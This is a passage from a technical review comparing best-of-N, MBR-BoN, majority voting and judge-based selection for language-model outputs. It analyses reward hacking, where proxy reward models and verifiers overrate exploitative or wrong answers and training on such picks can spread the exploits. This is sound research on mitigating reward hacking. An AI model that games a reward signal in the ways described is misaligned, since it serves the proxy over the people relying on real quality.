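The PairRM rows provide little evidence about regularisation. Four different penalised rules score almost exactly 50 with this proxy, which suggests that the scale of its scores is so large that even a β of 20 rarely changes the chosen response. Ichihara and colleagues suspected this for the length rule and reran it with β up to 5,000.

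### Where the large gains come from

Both large gains occur where the proxy is almost unrelated to the judge. With SHP-Large on the harmlessness prompts, a random answer beats BoN's answer 52.7% of the time. Sampling and scoring 128 answers therefore gives BoN no advantage over generating one answer and returning it.

Modelling proxy and gold rewards as jointly normal helps to separate an uninformative proxy from reward hacking. With a rank correlation of 0.39, a random answer should beat the best of 128 about 22% of the time, which fits well with the 20.5% observed for OASST on AlpacaFarm. With a correlation of 0.09, a random answer should win about 43% of the time, but Ichihara and colleagues observed 52.7%. For SHP-XL on the same prompts, the predicted rate is 39% and the observed rate is 46.3%.

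This calculation is not in the paper, and real rewards need not be normal. Still, BoN falls furthest short of the predicted result in these two settings, which are also where MBR-BoN gains most. On harmlessness prompts, the answers that the SHP models score highest seem to be worse than the overall correlation would suggest, which is what reward hacking would produce.

Part of the gain comes from MBR decoding alone, which ignores the proxy. Its win rate is 57.4% with SHP-Large and 50.7% with SHP-XL. MBR-BoN raises these rates by 4.8 and 6.4 points, so even a weak reward helped when combined with typicality. MBR-BoN's 62.2% win rate with SHP-Large also means that it returned a different answer from BoN on at least 24.4% of the prompts, because a tie counts as half a win.

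However, BoN with 128 samples is a weak baseline in these two settings. An operator who has the judged development set needed to tune β could instead use it to tune N, or to tune soft best-of-N, as Khalaf and colleagues propose. With SHP-Large on harmlessness, setting N to 1 would score 52.7 in this table, and some value between 1 and 128 might score higher. Ichihara and colleagues do not include a tuned N as a baseline, so we cannot tell from their win rates how much of the 12-point gain requires the consensus term.

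### Why most gains are small

MBR decoding has a higher win rate against BoN than random selection does in all fifteen rows, so Eurus tends to score central answers higher than randomly selected ones. The consensus term may still not be useful, since the proxy reward may already score central answers higher for the same reasons.

The Gaussian illustration gives a precise condition. Its inequality for when a small β helps is equivalent to

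corr(centrality, quality) > corr(centrality, proxy) × corr(proxy, quality).

The right-hand side is the correlation with quality that centrality would have if it carried no information beyond the proxy reward. Suppose the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.4, and centrality's correlation is 0.2 with both the proxy and quality. The condition holds easily, because 0.2 is greater than 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. But the best combination of the two has a correlation of only 0.418 with quality, against 0.4 for the proxy alone. At N = 128, expected quality rises from 1.04 to 1.09 standard deviations, and the win rate against BoN would be about 51.5%.

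A gain of that size is smaller than the largest possible standard error on AlpacaFarm. Detecting it reliably could take over 4,000 prompts if the two rules seldom chose the same answer. The AlpacaFarm results therefore rule out a large benefit with these proxies but not a small one.

With RM-Mistral-7B, the strongest proxy, MBR-BoN has a win rate of 49.9 on all three datasets. Ichihara and colleagues warn that regularisation can reduce performance when the proxy agrees closely with the gold model, because it makes selection too cautious. Their tuned results hide most of this risk, since the search could always choose a β small enough to leave BoN's answers almost unchanged. MBR decoding's win rates of 13.0, 14.8 and 6.1 show how much excessive regularisation would hurt performance. Reusing a large β from a weak proxy with a strong one could lower the win rate by far more than MBR-BoN raised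 it anywhere in the table.

Jinnai and colleagues used average gold scores, which can also show a benefit that win rates miss. If MBR-BoN changes the answer on a fifth of the prompts, gaining 3 gold points on half of those and losing 1 point on the other half, the average rises by 0.2 points while the win rate stays at 50%. A rule that prevents occasional very bad answers would produce this pattern. The two papers used nearly the same tuned β for their shared settings, so the difference in metrics could explain why the first paper found clearer improvements than the AlpacaFarm win rates suggest. Testing this would require the distribution of score differences between the two rules, which neither paper gives.

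### The KL and stochastic variants

RBoN-KL never scores above 50. Tuning selected a β of 0.0001, the lowest value in the grid, in all fifteen settings. As β approaches zero, any of these penalties reproduces BoN and scores 50, so even 0.0001 was too strong with the SHP models on AlpacaFarm and helpfulness prompts, where RBoN-KL scores 13.9 to 26.4. At that value, a difference of 300 nats in log-probability still changes the penalty by 0.03 reward points, which may be more than the gap between the leading answers on the SHP scale. Including smaller values of β in the grid would have brought the scores closer to 50.

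There is also little reason to expect favouring probable answers to help. The correlation between an answer's log-probability and its Eurus score was −0.22 on AlpacaFarm, 0.09 on harmlessness and −0.10 on helpfulness. Log-probability correlated much more strongly with length (−0.85 to −0.92), so in practice RBoN-KL favours short answers.

SRBoN-KL does even worse, losing to random selection in ten of the fifteen settings. These results are hard to reconcile with its formula, which makes the answer that RBoN-KL returns at the same β the most likely output. At β = 0.0001, SRBoN-KL should return that answer almost every time. With OASST on AlpacaFarm, this would give a win rate of about 48, yet the paper reports 12.6 with a tuned β of 20. Numerical overflow may be the cause, since a reward of 1 at β = 0.0001 requires computing e^10,000 and double-precision arithmetic overflows at about e^709.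 Until someone checks the code, the SRBoN-KL figures are weak evidence about the method itself.

SRBoN-WD's win rates range from 49.5 to 51.2. In eight settings its tuned β was 0.001 or less, so with cosine distance it can only return answers whose reward is within 0.002 points of that of BoN's answer. It is practically BoN in those settings, but its win rates there span the same range, which gives a rough idea of how much win rates can vary when regularisation decides only near-ties.

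### A rule based on length

The follow-up's other new method, sentence-length regularised BoN, ignores similarity and adjusts the reward for length:

y_L(x) = argmax over y in Y_ref of [ R(x, y) − β/|y| ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The penalty is largest for very short answers and shrinks quickly. At β = 20, an answer of 50 tokens has an advantage of 0.4 reward points over one of 25 tokens, but 256 tokens are worth only 0.08 points more than 128.

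Probability-based penalties favour short answers, and Ichihara and colleagues designed the length rule to counter this. They derive it from total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Let μ be the distribution that gives each answer y in the pool probability 1/(Z|y|), where Z is the sum of 1/|y| over the pool. The total variation distance between μ and a policy that always returns y is 1 − 1/(Z|y|). Adding β times this distance to the reward gives the length rule, apart from a constant and the factor 1/Z.

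The length rule adds the distance term, so it rewards answers that are far from a distribution favouring short ones. MBR-BoN instead penalises distance from the reference policy. The length rule therefore doesn't keep answers typical, and calling it a regulariser is misleading. Its derivation also divides β by Z, which varies with the pool, so a fixed β in the final rule corresponds to a different strength for each prompt.

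Despite this, the length rule performs about as well as MBR-BoN in most settings. Its win rate is higher in nine of the fifteen, lower in five and equal in one. In their abstract, Ichihara and colleagues describe the length rule as better than the earlier methods. However, the three differences larger than two points all favour MBR-BoN and involve the SHP models. The largest is on the harmlessness prompts with SHP-Large, where MBR-BoN scores 62.2 and the length rule 54.8.

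With OASST as the proxy, the two rules perform similarly on the hh-rlhf prompts, and the length rule leads on AlpacaFarm by 52.0 to 50.6. To find out why, Ichihara and colleagues examined the five answers per prompt that each proxy scored highest. Among OASST's top five, longer answers tended to get higher Eurus scores, with correlations of 0.27 on AlpacaFarm, 0.24 on harmlessness and 0.28 on helpfulness. Over all the answers, the correlation was only about 0.1.

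There are two explanations. Longer answers may really be better among those OASST scores highest, for instance because OASST scores brief replies too highly. Or Eurus may score long answers too highly, and even a slight bias could raise the win rate without any improvement in quality. Suppose Eurus gives the longer of two equally good answers the higher score 60% of the time, and a rule returns a longer answer than BoN on 20% of prompts and the same answer on the rest. With ties counted as half a win, the rule's win rate would be 52%.

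The same bias could help MBR-BoN if central answers tend to be longer than BoN's choices. A one-line reply may be far from the centre of a pool of full paragraphs, while a long answer has more room to cover what the others discuss. Neither paper reports how the MBR objective relates to length or compares the lengths of the answers that MBR-BoN and BoN return. An easy test of this explanation would be to compare the two rules only on prompts where their answers have similar lengths.

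Length is less likely to explain the gains with SHP-Large. On helpfulness prompts, the correlation between length and Eurus score averaged −0.04 among the five responses that SHP-Large scored highest, and the length rule scored 49.9 against 52.4 for MBR-BoN. On harmlessness prompts, the correlation averaged 0.10, which is probably too weak to account for a win rate of 62.2, though both correlations varied widely.

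A more flexible method could learn whether to favour or penalise probable answers. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) add a weighted log-probability to the proxy reward, much as RBoN-KL does, but allow the weight to be negative. They fit the weights on a small set of prompts with gold rewards. On AlpacaFarm, where probable answers tend to be short and to score lower under Eurus, fitting might well give a negative weight, and the method would then behave like the length rule. Their experiments cover visual questions and mathematics, however, so they do not test this.

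### What the gold model can and cannot establish

Random mistakes by the judge would not create the large gains, because they pull every win rate towards 50%. If Eurus's verdicts differed from people's on a random quarter of comparisons, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 55%. Systematic biases are a bigger concern, since a selection rule can benefit from them without choosing better answers. Length bias is the clearest candidate, but Eurus might also give higher scores to a conventional structure or tone, which would help a rule that selects typical answers.

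The studies also used Eurus both to choose β and to judge the result. They used separate prompts for the two steps, so β could not overfit the evaluation prompts. But if Eurus scores typical answers too highly, the search would select a higher β, and the evaluation would count that as success. An operator whose users rank answers differently from Eurus would need a different β.

Jinnai and colleagues partly addressed this by selecting answers with one proxy and judging them with each of the others and with PairRM. With a suitable β, MBR-BoN scored higher than BoN except when the proxy and the judge were closely related. SHP-Large and SHP-XL, which were trained the same way, had a correlation of 0.66, and the best β was close to zero when one judged answers the other had selected. OASST and PairRM had correlations of only 0.29 and 0.20 with SHP-Large, and when they judged its selections, the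 best β was between 0.1 and 1.

The benefit is therefore not specific to Eurus. The consensus term seems to remove choices that only one reward model would have scored highly. However, the replacement judges are the same weak models used as proxies elsewhere, so a higher score from them shows agreement between models and not necessarily better answers. Several reward models can share a bias towards long or conventional text. Jinnai and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be desirable.

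### Other language models and independent tests

Both groups also tested models other than Mistral 7B. Jinnai and colleagues repeated the selection experiment with Dolly, an older 3-billion-parameter model, and report similar patterns. Ichihara and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all three datasets and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaFarm. They report that MBR-BoN did better than the baselines with Qwen, as with Mistral. For Mistral on AlpacaFarm, though, the win rates in their table were between 49.0 and 50.7, so "better" may mean a very small margin at a well-chosen β.

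The paper plots win rates over a range of β for Beaver, Open Llama and Tulu, three more proxies that had done poorly on RewardBench in some cases. It does not add them to the main table or draw a separate conclusion from them.

The newest generator in either study is Qwen2.5, from September 2024. No generator has more than 8 billion parameters, and the main experiments limited answers to 256 tokens. Current models are much larger and often write far longer answers. They have also usually had extensive preference training, which could make an exploit common in the pool and so weaken the consensus term's effect on it. Stronger reward models could also reduce the benefit, as the results with RM-Mistral-7B suggest.

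The two direct studies share authors, and as of October 2026 no independent group appears to have published a simulation with MBR-BoN as a baseline. Other researchers still use the same design. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 prompts and up to 405 answers each from two small Gemma models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Of the three proxies tested, a conventional one gave its selected answers the highest scores, but the judge ranked those answers lowest. The paper's remedy is to train a better reward model, and the experiment still selects answers by the highest proxy reward.

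Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a method closer to MBR-BoN. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. At selection time, they subtract the network's prediction error from the reward, so more unusual answers receive a larger penalty. Both methods measure how unusual each individual answer is, but the network learns what is typical from a training set, while MBR-BoN uses the other answers to the same prompt. Their experiments do not include MBR-BoN, so they do not show which measure better identifies overrated answers.

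## Evidence from tasks with checkable answers

When a problem has a known answer, an evaluator can measure a solution's true quality as 1 or 0 by checking its final answer, without a gold reward model. The utility function is also exact, because two solutions either reach the same final answer or do not. Researchers have compared reward-based selection with consensus on many such tasks, usually without mentioning minimum Bayes risk.

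### Majority voting as minimum Bayes risk decoding

Let U(y, y′) be 1 if solutions y and y′ end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. The MBR objective of y is then the share of the N samples that reach its answer, and MBR decoding returns the most common answer. *It's MBR All the Way Down* points out that this is majority voting (though the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes), which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) called self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Unlike MAP decoding, which requires whole texts to match, voting adds up the probability of every line of reasoning that reaches an answer.

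Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per problem from PaLM-540B, a Google language model. On GSM8K, voting among these solutions raised accuracy to 74.4%, compared with 56.5% for a single solution generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting PaLM's votes by the probability of each solution reduced accuracy to 59.9%. Correcting those probabilities for length raised it to 74.1%, no better than weighting all votes equally. The model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities per token.

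MBR-BoN scores each solution by its proxy reward plus β times the MBR objective, which with this utility is the vote share of the solution's answer. Solutions with the same answer have the same vote share, so among them MBR-BoN can select only the one with the highest proxy reward.

### Ten samples, three answers

Suppose ten samples give three different answers to a problem.

| Answer | Samples | Vote share | Highest reward | Sum of rewards |
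|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 17 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

BoN returns 17 and voting returns 12. The reward for 17 is 0.10 higher than for 15, but its vote share is 0.2 lower, so MBR-BoN switches from 17 to 15 at β = 0.5. The reward for 15 is 0.25 higher than for 12, but its vote share is 0.3 lower, so MBR-BoN switches from 15 to 12 at about β = 0.83. Between those values it returns 15, which has fairly high scores and was reached by more than one solution.

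A common alternative, weighted best-of-N, adds up the rewards of all solutions that reach the same answer. It returns 12 here because six mediocre rewards sum to more than three good ones.

Reward-summing also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward makes the sums 0.6, 1.2 and 0.55, so 15 wins. Subtracting 1 instead makes them −3.0, −0.6 and −0.05, and 17 wins because each additional vote now lowers an answer's total. These shifts do not affect BoN or MBR-BoN. One advantage of reward-summing is that multiplying every reward by ten never changes its winner.

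### Verifiers that lose accuracy at large N

Over-selection was observed in mathematics before preference-based alignment became common. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained a verifier, a reward model that predicts whether a solution is correct. They trained it on 100 sampled solutions per problem, labelled by their final answers. When they used 6-billion-parameter models and picked the solution with the highest verifier score, accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell. They suggest that a longer search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier.

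They improved on this by letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer. Accuracy was highest when the top three to five voted out of 100 samples, and when about the top 30 voted out of 3,200. In the ten-sample example, a vote among the top three, four, five or six solutions returns 15. The reward model's ranking determines which solutions vote, but a solution it overrates still gets only one vote.

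### Voting on the output of best-of-N

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) develops a smoother version of this idea. BoN's answer depends on which samples are in the pool, so it can return a wrong answer in a particular run even when the correct answer is its most likely output. Majority-of-the-Bests (MoB) estimates BoN's most likely output. It repeatedly draws m solutions from the pool with replacement, recording the answer of the highest-scoring one each time, and returns the answer it recorded most often.

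No simulation is necessary, because the probability that the solution ranked k-th from the bottom wins a draw is

(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m.

The sums in the example imply that all three solutions with the answer 15 score higher than every solution with the answer 12. With m = 3, the answer 15 therefore wins 51% of draws, 17 wins 27% and 12 wins 22%. MoB is equivalent to voting at m = 1, returns 15 for every m from 2 to 6, and returns 17 from m = 7.

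MoB is a vote in which each solution's weight depends only on its reward rank. With N = 128 and m = 11, about the square root of N, the top solution has 8% of the total weight, however high its reward. This is an advantage over MBR-BoN, where a large enough reward error can overcome any fixed β. MoB can also be seen as MBR decoding that measures consensus among best-of-m outputs instead of samples from the reference policy.

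Rakhsha and colleagues tested three language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with two reward models, ArmoRM and GRM, on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500 (harder competition problems), MMLU-Pro mathematics, MMLU-Pro chemistry, and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives accuracy in six of the thirty settings at N = 128.

| Benchmark | Language model | Reward model | BoN | Voting | Reward sum | MoB |
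|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama 3.1 8B | ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5 3B | GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | Gemma 2 9B | ArmoRM | 56.6 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 58.1 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | Gemma 2 9B | ArmoRM | 60.5 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B | ArmoRM | 84.2 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | GRM | 78.1 | 75.8 | 36.4 | 78.5 |

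Voting beat BoN in ten of the thirty settings and lost in the other twenty. MoB beat BoN in 23, equalled it in two and trailed it by less than a point in five. Its largest gain was 11.4 points, on MATH500 with Llama and ArmoRM. The standard errors, about 1.1 points, were calculated as if four runs on the same 500 questions were independent, so they understate the uncertainty about new questions. Differences of a point or so therefore mean little.

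Reward-summing beat voting in all fifteen settings with ArmoRM but in only seven with GRM. On CommonsenseQA with GRM and Llama, it was less than half as accurate as voting. The paper does not explain why, but negative reward scores could cause this, as in the example. Verifier-weighted voting can work well with suitable scores. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) reports that verifier-weighted voting beat plain voting in over 96% of comparisons on the same sets of solutions.

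### Removing rare answers before selection

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses frequency as a filter. It discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α, then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. In the ten-sample example, it returns 15 for any α above 0.1 and up to 0.3. The method can also submit several answers, but the results here are for submitting only one.

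One experiment on MATH500 used AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, to score 500 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B. Best-of-N reached 83.6% accuracy, voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α.

The lowest threshold, 0.003, removes only answers that appear once among the 500 samples. Removing them raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0%, a net gain of twelve problems. On these problems, much of BoN's shortfall therefore came from high scores for answers that the model almost never gave, which are the errors a consensus term should catch. The best threshold beat voting by only five problems, and it was chosen using the same problems on which the two were compared.

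Di and colleagues score each answer by the average reward of its solutions, both in BoN and in their own method, which probably exaggerates BoN's weakness. Averaging reduces the noise in the scores of common answers but not in the score of an answer with a single solution, so an answer that appears once and gets a high reward by chance wins more easily than under ordinary BoN.

They also varied N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24, a set of competition problems. BoN tended to become less accurate as N grew, and the accuracy of voting stayed low throughout. Best-of-Majority beat both from N = 200 upward, and its accuracy did not decline much. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for over three percentage points of accuracy.

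Neither *Majority of the Bests* nor *Best-of-Majority* includes MBR-BoN as a baseline, although both cite Jinnai and colleagues. Their results support combining reward with frequency but do not show how an additive β term would compare with a filter or a rank-weighted vote.

### When most samples share an error

Voting works when right answers agree more often than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that they do, because different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that an unweighted vote is optimal for equally accurate voters, but the proof assumes that their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options. Errors are not evenly spread when a problem has a tempting mistake, because they concentrate on one wrong answer.

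More samples then make the vote worse. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) shows the vote converging on the model's own most likely answer as the number of samples grows. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) bounds the speed. If the right answer has probability p and a wrong one has a higher probability q, the chance that voting finds the right answer is at most

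exp(−N(√q − √p)²).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, this limit is 40% at N = 128 and less than 0.1% at N = 1,000. A single sample would be right 30% of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that, for small models, voting over 64 samples gives lower expected accuracy than a single sample on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither agreement among the samples nor the model's token-level uncertainty identified those problems in advance. An operator therefore cannot rely on agreement to decide when it is safe to raise β.

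A good verifier can sometimes select a correct answer that only a minority of samples give. With Gemma and ArmoRM on MMLU-Pro chemistry, BoN was right 56.6% of the time and voting 43.4%, so in at least 13% of runs BoN selected a correct answer that voting missed. Reward-summing recovered only two points of the difference. MBR-BoN with a large β would lose the whole gain from the reward model.

A true-or-false question shows how the rules differ. Rakhsha and colleagues suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, plus exponentially distributed noise. If the noise averages 1 and a sample is correct with probability p, BoN's success rate with unlimited samples is

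e·p / (1 − p + e·p).

MoB then always succeeds when this rate is above one half and always fails when it is below. Extending the calculation to MBR-BoN gives odds of success equal to the BoN odds times exp(β(2p − 1)). The table uses β = 2.

| Chance that one sample is correct | Voting | BoN | MBR-BoN | MoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 54% | 34% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 17% | 0% |

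The extra term in MBR-BoN helps when most samples are correct and hurts when most are wrong, regardless of the reward model's scores. MoB can select a minority answer if the reward model favours it strongly enough, as in the second row. In the last row, the answer is too rare even for MoB, and only BoN has a fair chance of finding it. This is consistent with the experiments, where replacing 128 samples with a smaller m did the most harm when the rewards were accurate but the language model was weak.

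Di and colleagues prove that voting can fail even with a perfect reward model, and that weighting the votes by reward does not always fix it. Suppose the correct answer has a reward of 1 and makes up 10% of the samples, while two wrong answers have rewards of 0.5 and make up 45% each. Reward-weighted voting gives each wrong answer a score of 0.225 and the correct answer 0.1, so it returns a wrong answer. BoN returns the correct one, as does MBR-BoN if β is below about 1.43.

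The benefit of trusting the reward depends on the language model as well as the verifier. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) finds that BoN and reward-weighted voting with AceMath models were often less accurate than plain voting. But the reward models helped when applied to eight solutions from a small Qwen3 model that answered without extended reasoning, where plain voting was only 7% to 18% accurate. An operator who replaces the language model should therefore choose β again, even if the reward model stays the same.

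When majority voting picks a wrong answer, often no other selection rule could have picked a correct one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examined 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. Majority voting was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%, so perfect selection could have added 9.3 percentage points. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 responses was correct.

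### Consensus among different models

Samples from one model share its systematic errors, so their votes are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) quantifies the effect as an effective number of voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of samples and γ is the correlation between their votes. At γ = 0.1, the vote share from a thousand samples is about as stable as that from ten independent ones.

MBR can use other models as voters, since the texts a candidate is compared with need not come from the model that wrote it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this with solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2 and a panel of models from other families. Consensus across models beat voting among DeepSeek's own samples by 20 points on AIME 2024 and 8.3 on OlympiadBench, both competition benchmarks. The gains were under 3 points on two sets of expert-level questions, and the two methods tied where accuracy was already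 near its ceiling.

Different models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### From final answers to open-ended text

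Exact match is useless for long free-form replies. If all the replies differ, they get equal vote shares and MBR-BoN reduces to BoN. Wang and colleagues note that self-consistency needs a fixed set of answers, but suggest it could extend to open text with a good measure of whether two replies agree or contradict each other.

Embedding similarity is a weaker measure because it can miss a contradiction between two similar texts. MBR decoding also inherits the faults of its utility function. *It's MBR All the Way Down* cites research in which using the translation metric COMET as the utility increased errors in names and numbers, which COMET is insensitive to. Other research found that people did not prefer the MBR setting with the best metric score.

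There is also less reason to trust consensus on open-ended tasks. Di and colleagues assume a single correct answer, so correct solutions agree, and an unusual answer to an arithmetic problem is probably wrong. A request for advice or a story has many good responses, which may be very different from each other, while bland ones are similar. The best story in the pool may therefore be an unusual one.

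The selection problem carries over better. ArmoRM and GRM are general reward models of the kind used to align chatbots, and on mathematics problems they gave high scores to wrong answers that consensus could remove. The danger of shared errors probably carries over too.

Code falls between the two kinds of task. Programs that look different can do the same thing, so some researchers run the candidates and use agreement between their outputs as the utility. This keeps most of the advantage of exact match without requiring identical code. A similar utility for prose would have to compare the claims in two replies, which cosine similarity between embeddings does only roughly.

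## Judgements by language models and by people

Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, so evaluating the responses depends on judgement. Jinnai and colleagues relied mainly on the Eurus reward model, but in one experiment they also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, grade the answers. Other researchers have used a language model as the utility function in MBR decoding, and translation researchers have had human raters compare MBR outputs.

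### Training on the answers that MBR-BoN selects

Jinnai and colleagues used MBR-BoN to produce training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. People usually pick the preferred answer, but a selection rule such as MBR-BoN can also pick it.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled 128 answers from Mistral 7B and used OASST as the proxy reward model. They used either MBR-BoN or BoN to pick the preferred answer, and the rejected answer was always the one with the lowest proxy reward. They then trained Mistral on about 9,700 AlpacaFarm prompts, or on 5,000 prompts from each of the two hh-rlhf subsets, and averaged the results of three training runs.

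Eurus gave higher scores to the models trained on responses selected by MBR-BoN than to those trained on responses selected by BoN. Both did better than models trained on pairs made from only two samples. GPT-4o graded answers to 300 prompts per dataset on a scale of 1 to 10 and also gave higher scores to the models trained with MBR-BoN.

This use of MBR-BoN avoids most of the computation the method needs at the time of use, since the trained model has to generate only one answer per prompt. Reward hacking may also be more serious in this setting. An exploit that BoN picks at the time of use gives one user a bad answer, but if BoN picks exploits as training examples, the model may learn to produce them regularly, and they would then be common in any pool sampled from it.

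Jinnai and colleagues suggest that the improvement occurs both because MBR-BoN chooses better answers and because those answers are more typical of the model being trained, which other research has found to make preference data more effective. Their experiment does not separate the two effects. If typicality alone helps training, MBR-BoN could be useful for making preference data even when the reward model is so accurate that MBR-BoN brings no gain at inference time.

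MBR-BoN corrects only the choice of the preferred answer in each pair. If the reward model badly underrates a good but unusual answer, that answer can become the rejected one, and DPO then trains the model to avoid it. Rejecting the answer with the lowest combined score would not solve this, because an unusual answer would score even lower.

GPT-4o agreed with Eurus at a rate of 0.708 on AlpacaFarm and 0.750 on hh-rlhf. The paper does not define this rate, but it is presumably the share of comparisons in which both preferred the same answer, which would be 0.5 by chance. Two judges who are each right 82% of the time and make independent errors would agree on about 71% of comparisons, but judges with a shared bias could agree just as often while being right less often. One possible bias is towards long answers, because the instructions to GPT-4o listed depth and level of detail among the criteria.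 Jinnai and colleagues considered human evaluation desirable, and neither judge replaces it.

### A language model as the utility function

*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) replaced text similarity with scores from a language model. The main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained to grade answers. It takes a prompt, a scoring guide, a candidate answer and a reference answer, then generates an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. For MBR decoding, each sampled answer is used in turn as the reference.

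Prometheus can also grade a candidate without a reference. BoN chooses the candidate with the highest such score, so the researchers could compare BoN and MBR decoding using the same judge.

They sampled 30 answers per prompt from five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o evaluated the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an answer to one of 805 prompts beats an answer from GPT-4, with a correction for length. MT-Bench grades answers in 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The table gives the average change relative to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Greedy decoding averaged 26.7% on AlpacaEval and 6.79 on MT-Bench.

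| Selection rule | AlpacaEval (points) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MBR, Prometheus judge | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| BoN, Prometheus judge | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR, BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR, ROUGE | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR, SFR-Embedder | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Longest answer | −3.51 | −0.04 |

ROUGE counts shared words, and BERTScore compares the words of two texts using contextual embeddings. SFR-Embedder represents each whole answer as one vector, the kind of utility Jinnai and colleagues used. SFR-Embedder was the only utility in the table that did worse than greedy decoding on AlpacaEval.

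Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with five more judges. MBR beat BoN with every judge, by 0.15 to 0.35 points on average, and larger judges gave larger gains. However, MBR may have won only because these judges are poor at grading without a reference. BoN with Starling-RM-7B, a conventional reward model, gained 0.34 points, slightly more than MBR with Prometheus-2-7B. MBR gained more than 0.34 points only with two much larger judges (0.39 and 0.41).

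The Starling result is more relevant to MBR-BoN, which also starts from a reward model. Wu and colleagues suggest that Starling was better suited to chat and that its continuous scores could distinguish between answers that Prometheus would give the same whole-number score. They did not test combining Starling's reward with a consensus term.

Judge-based MBR also requires a lot of computation. With 30 candidates, it runs the judge about 900 times per prompt, compared with 30 for BoN, and no mean embedding can replace the pairwise comparisons. In the one model examined, performance levelled off at about 20 candidates, which would still require about 400 runs.

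### Quality and agreement in one score

A judge with a reference can reward a candidate both for being good and for agreeing with the reference. As a simplification, suppose its score is a sum of the two:

U(y, y′) = q(y) + s(y, y′),

where q(y) is the judge's opinion of the candidate itself and s(y, y′) measures agreement. Averaging over the pool gives

q(y) + (1/N) Σ s(y, y′).

This has the same form as MBR-BoN, with q(y) as the proxy reward. Here the judge's training and instructions determine how much agreement counts, whereas in MBR-BoN the operator sets this with β.

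The formula also suggests that judge-based MBR should protect well against inconsistent grading but poorly against a consistent bias, unless the agreement term happens to penalise the biased answers. If the judge makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each comparison, averaging over 30 references reduces the standard deviation to about 0.09. But if the judge always adds half a point for a confident tone, a confident answer gets that bonus in all 30 comparisons, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

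Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results, this smoothing effect and the judges' weakness without references. Averaging 30 reference-free scores for each candidate would distinguish between them, but their paper does not include that baseline.

Wu and colleagues also tested universal self-consistency, which gives a language model all 30 answers at once and asks it to pick the most consistent one. They told the model to ignore quality and correctness. With two Llama-3.1 models, this raised AlpacaEval win rates by an average of 2.35 points over greedy decoding, compared with 4.85 points for MBR with Prometheus. Agreement alone may account for about half of the gain, though the two methods also used different judges and procedures.

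The gains from judge-based MBR were largest on writing tasks, including creative writing, and smaller on mathematics and coding. This is surprising if consensus works best where there is one correct answer. The low sampling temperature of 0.3 may partly explain the result, because it makes a model's answers more alike and leaves fewer unusual ones for MBR to discard. The judge may also contribute, because it can give a good story a high score even when the story has little in common with the reference. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that reasoning problems leave fewer good candidates to choose from and are harder to judge.

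### Human comparisons and self-training

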